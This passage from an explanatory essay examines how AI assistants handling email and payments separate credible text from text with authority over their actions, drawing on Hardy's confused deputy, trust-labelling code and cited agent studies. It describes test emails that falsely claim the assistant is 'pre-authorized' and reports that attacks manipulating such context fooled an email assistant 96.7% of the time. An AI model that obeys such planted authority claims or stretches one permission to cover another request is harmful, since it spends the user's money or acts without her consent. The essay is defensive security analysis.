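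The researchers also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.39, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems slightly too strong, since the reduction was larger for impossible statistics. For three of the other models, the checklist barely reduced the influence of impossible statistics or even increased it.

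Asking a model to judge its sources first may not help much either. In a small preliminary test, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate the trustworthiness of its retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers to factual questions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, so a company shouldn't rely on the model to notice when a document with a trusted label is wrong.

### Credibility and authority

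Deciding whether to believe a text is different from deciding whether it may direct the assistant. A weather service can be highly credible about tomorrow's storm, but it has no authority to cancel the company's deliveries. The bookkeeper has authority to order a payment even if she is wrong about the amount owed, though the assistant should point out the error.

The confused deputy problem is one example of failing to separate whether a source is trusted from whether its text is safe to act on. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file.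 He didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with his output.

The information given to the compiler was accurate, since the file existed and the user had named it correctly. The compiler erred by using a permission it held for one purpose to carry out a request from someone who lacked that permission. Hardy's solution was to have the user supply a capability, which identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user could have supplied one for his own files but not for the billing records.

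An assistant that takes a payee from a stranger's email makes the same error, because it uses its own permission to make payments on behalf of someone who has no authority over the company's money. Taking the payee from the company's own supplier list avoids this.

The bookkeeper can also delegate some of her authority. When she asks the assistant to pay the invoice in the supplier's latest email, she lets the email determine the amount, within reason. It is less clear whether she also means to let it change the account the payment goes to. That depends on what she permitted, however honest the supplier is known to be.

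Claims about authority are harder to classify because they are statements of fact about who may do what. One of the test emails written for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian says the recipient's assistant "has been pre-authorized to send acknowledgment emails". If this is true, the assistant may send one. But the sender cannot create that permission by asserting it, so the assistant has to check with someone who could have granted it. *An Overview of Computer Security* draws a similar line between delegation and impersonation. If Susan has delegated a task to Thomas, he says openly that he is acting for her, and she will confirm it if asked.

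Other claims may give the user a good reason to act without giving the assistant permission to act for her. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. They consider it appropriate to confirm if the story is true. That seems right only if the user has already let the assistant arrange meetings.

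Agents have trouble making these distinctions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that attacks designed to manipulate such context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Even without attacks, agents treated permission for one request as covering another in the same message in up to 65% of cases.

### What a check before endorsement justifies

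Companies usually check untrusted text before they endorse it, but a check justifies relying only on the condition it tests.

A short program from Li and colleagues shows how little a trust label can guarantee. The program accepts an integer that anyone could have written, replaces it with 0 if it is negative, and labels the result as fully trusted by Alice, the user whose authority the program has. The check guarantees only that the result is not negative, so the number may still be incorrect or unsafe for Alice's other programs to use.

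Write φ for the condition that a check tests and ψ for the condition that the next step needs. The check justifies using a value v in that step if

φ(v) implies ψ(v).

In Li and colleagues' program, φ(v) is v ≥ 0. If another program uses the number to select one of ten items numbered 0 to 9, then ψ(v) is 0 ≤ v ≤ 9. The number 5,000 satisfies φ but not ψ. The compiler will not catch the error, because the number is already labeled as trusted by Alice.

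Li and colleagues also suggest that a program could endorse data from a network after checking its digital signature. This is reasonable if the next step only needs to know which key signed the data. A payment needs more. Each check on an invoice leaves something open:

| Check | What the company may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The email has a valid signature from the supplier's domain | The domain signed this content | whether someone has taken over an account there |
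| The amount matches the purchase order | The supplier is charging the agreed price | whether the goods arrived |
| The bank account matches the supplier list | The money will go to the account on the list | whether the list is right and the amount is owed |
| The invoice number is not among past payments | The company has no record of paying it | whether someone paid it under another number |

If all four checks succeed and the warehouse confirms the delivery, the company has good reason to pay, and a better one than any single check would provide. But none of these checks would show that paying today leaves too little for wages, so the company needs a separate rule about its balance.

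The endorsement should also cover only what was checked. If the assistant has compared only the account number with the supplier list, it should endorse that number and leave the rest of the email untrusted. Otherwise, checking the number would also give a trusted label to an unrelated instruction in the next paragraph. A label such as "matches the supplier list, checked on 3 March" would be more useful than "trusted", because a later program could determine whether the check it requires was done.

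The assistant must also pay the account whose number it checked, so it should store that number. If it searches for the latest email again just before paying, it may find a different one.

A person's approval has the same limits. If the bookkeeper clicks "approve" on a screen that shows the supplier's name and £100 but not the account number, she has approved the name and the amount without checking where the money will go.
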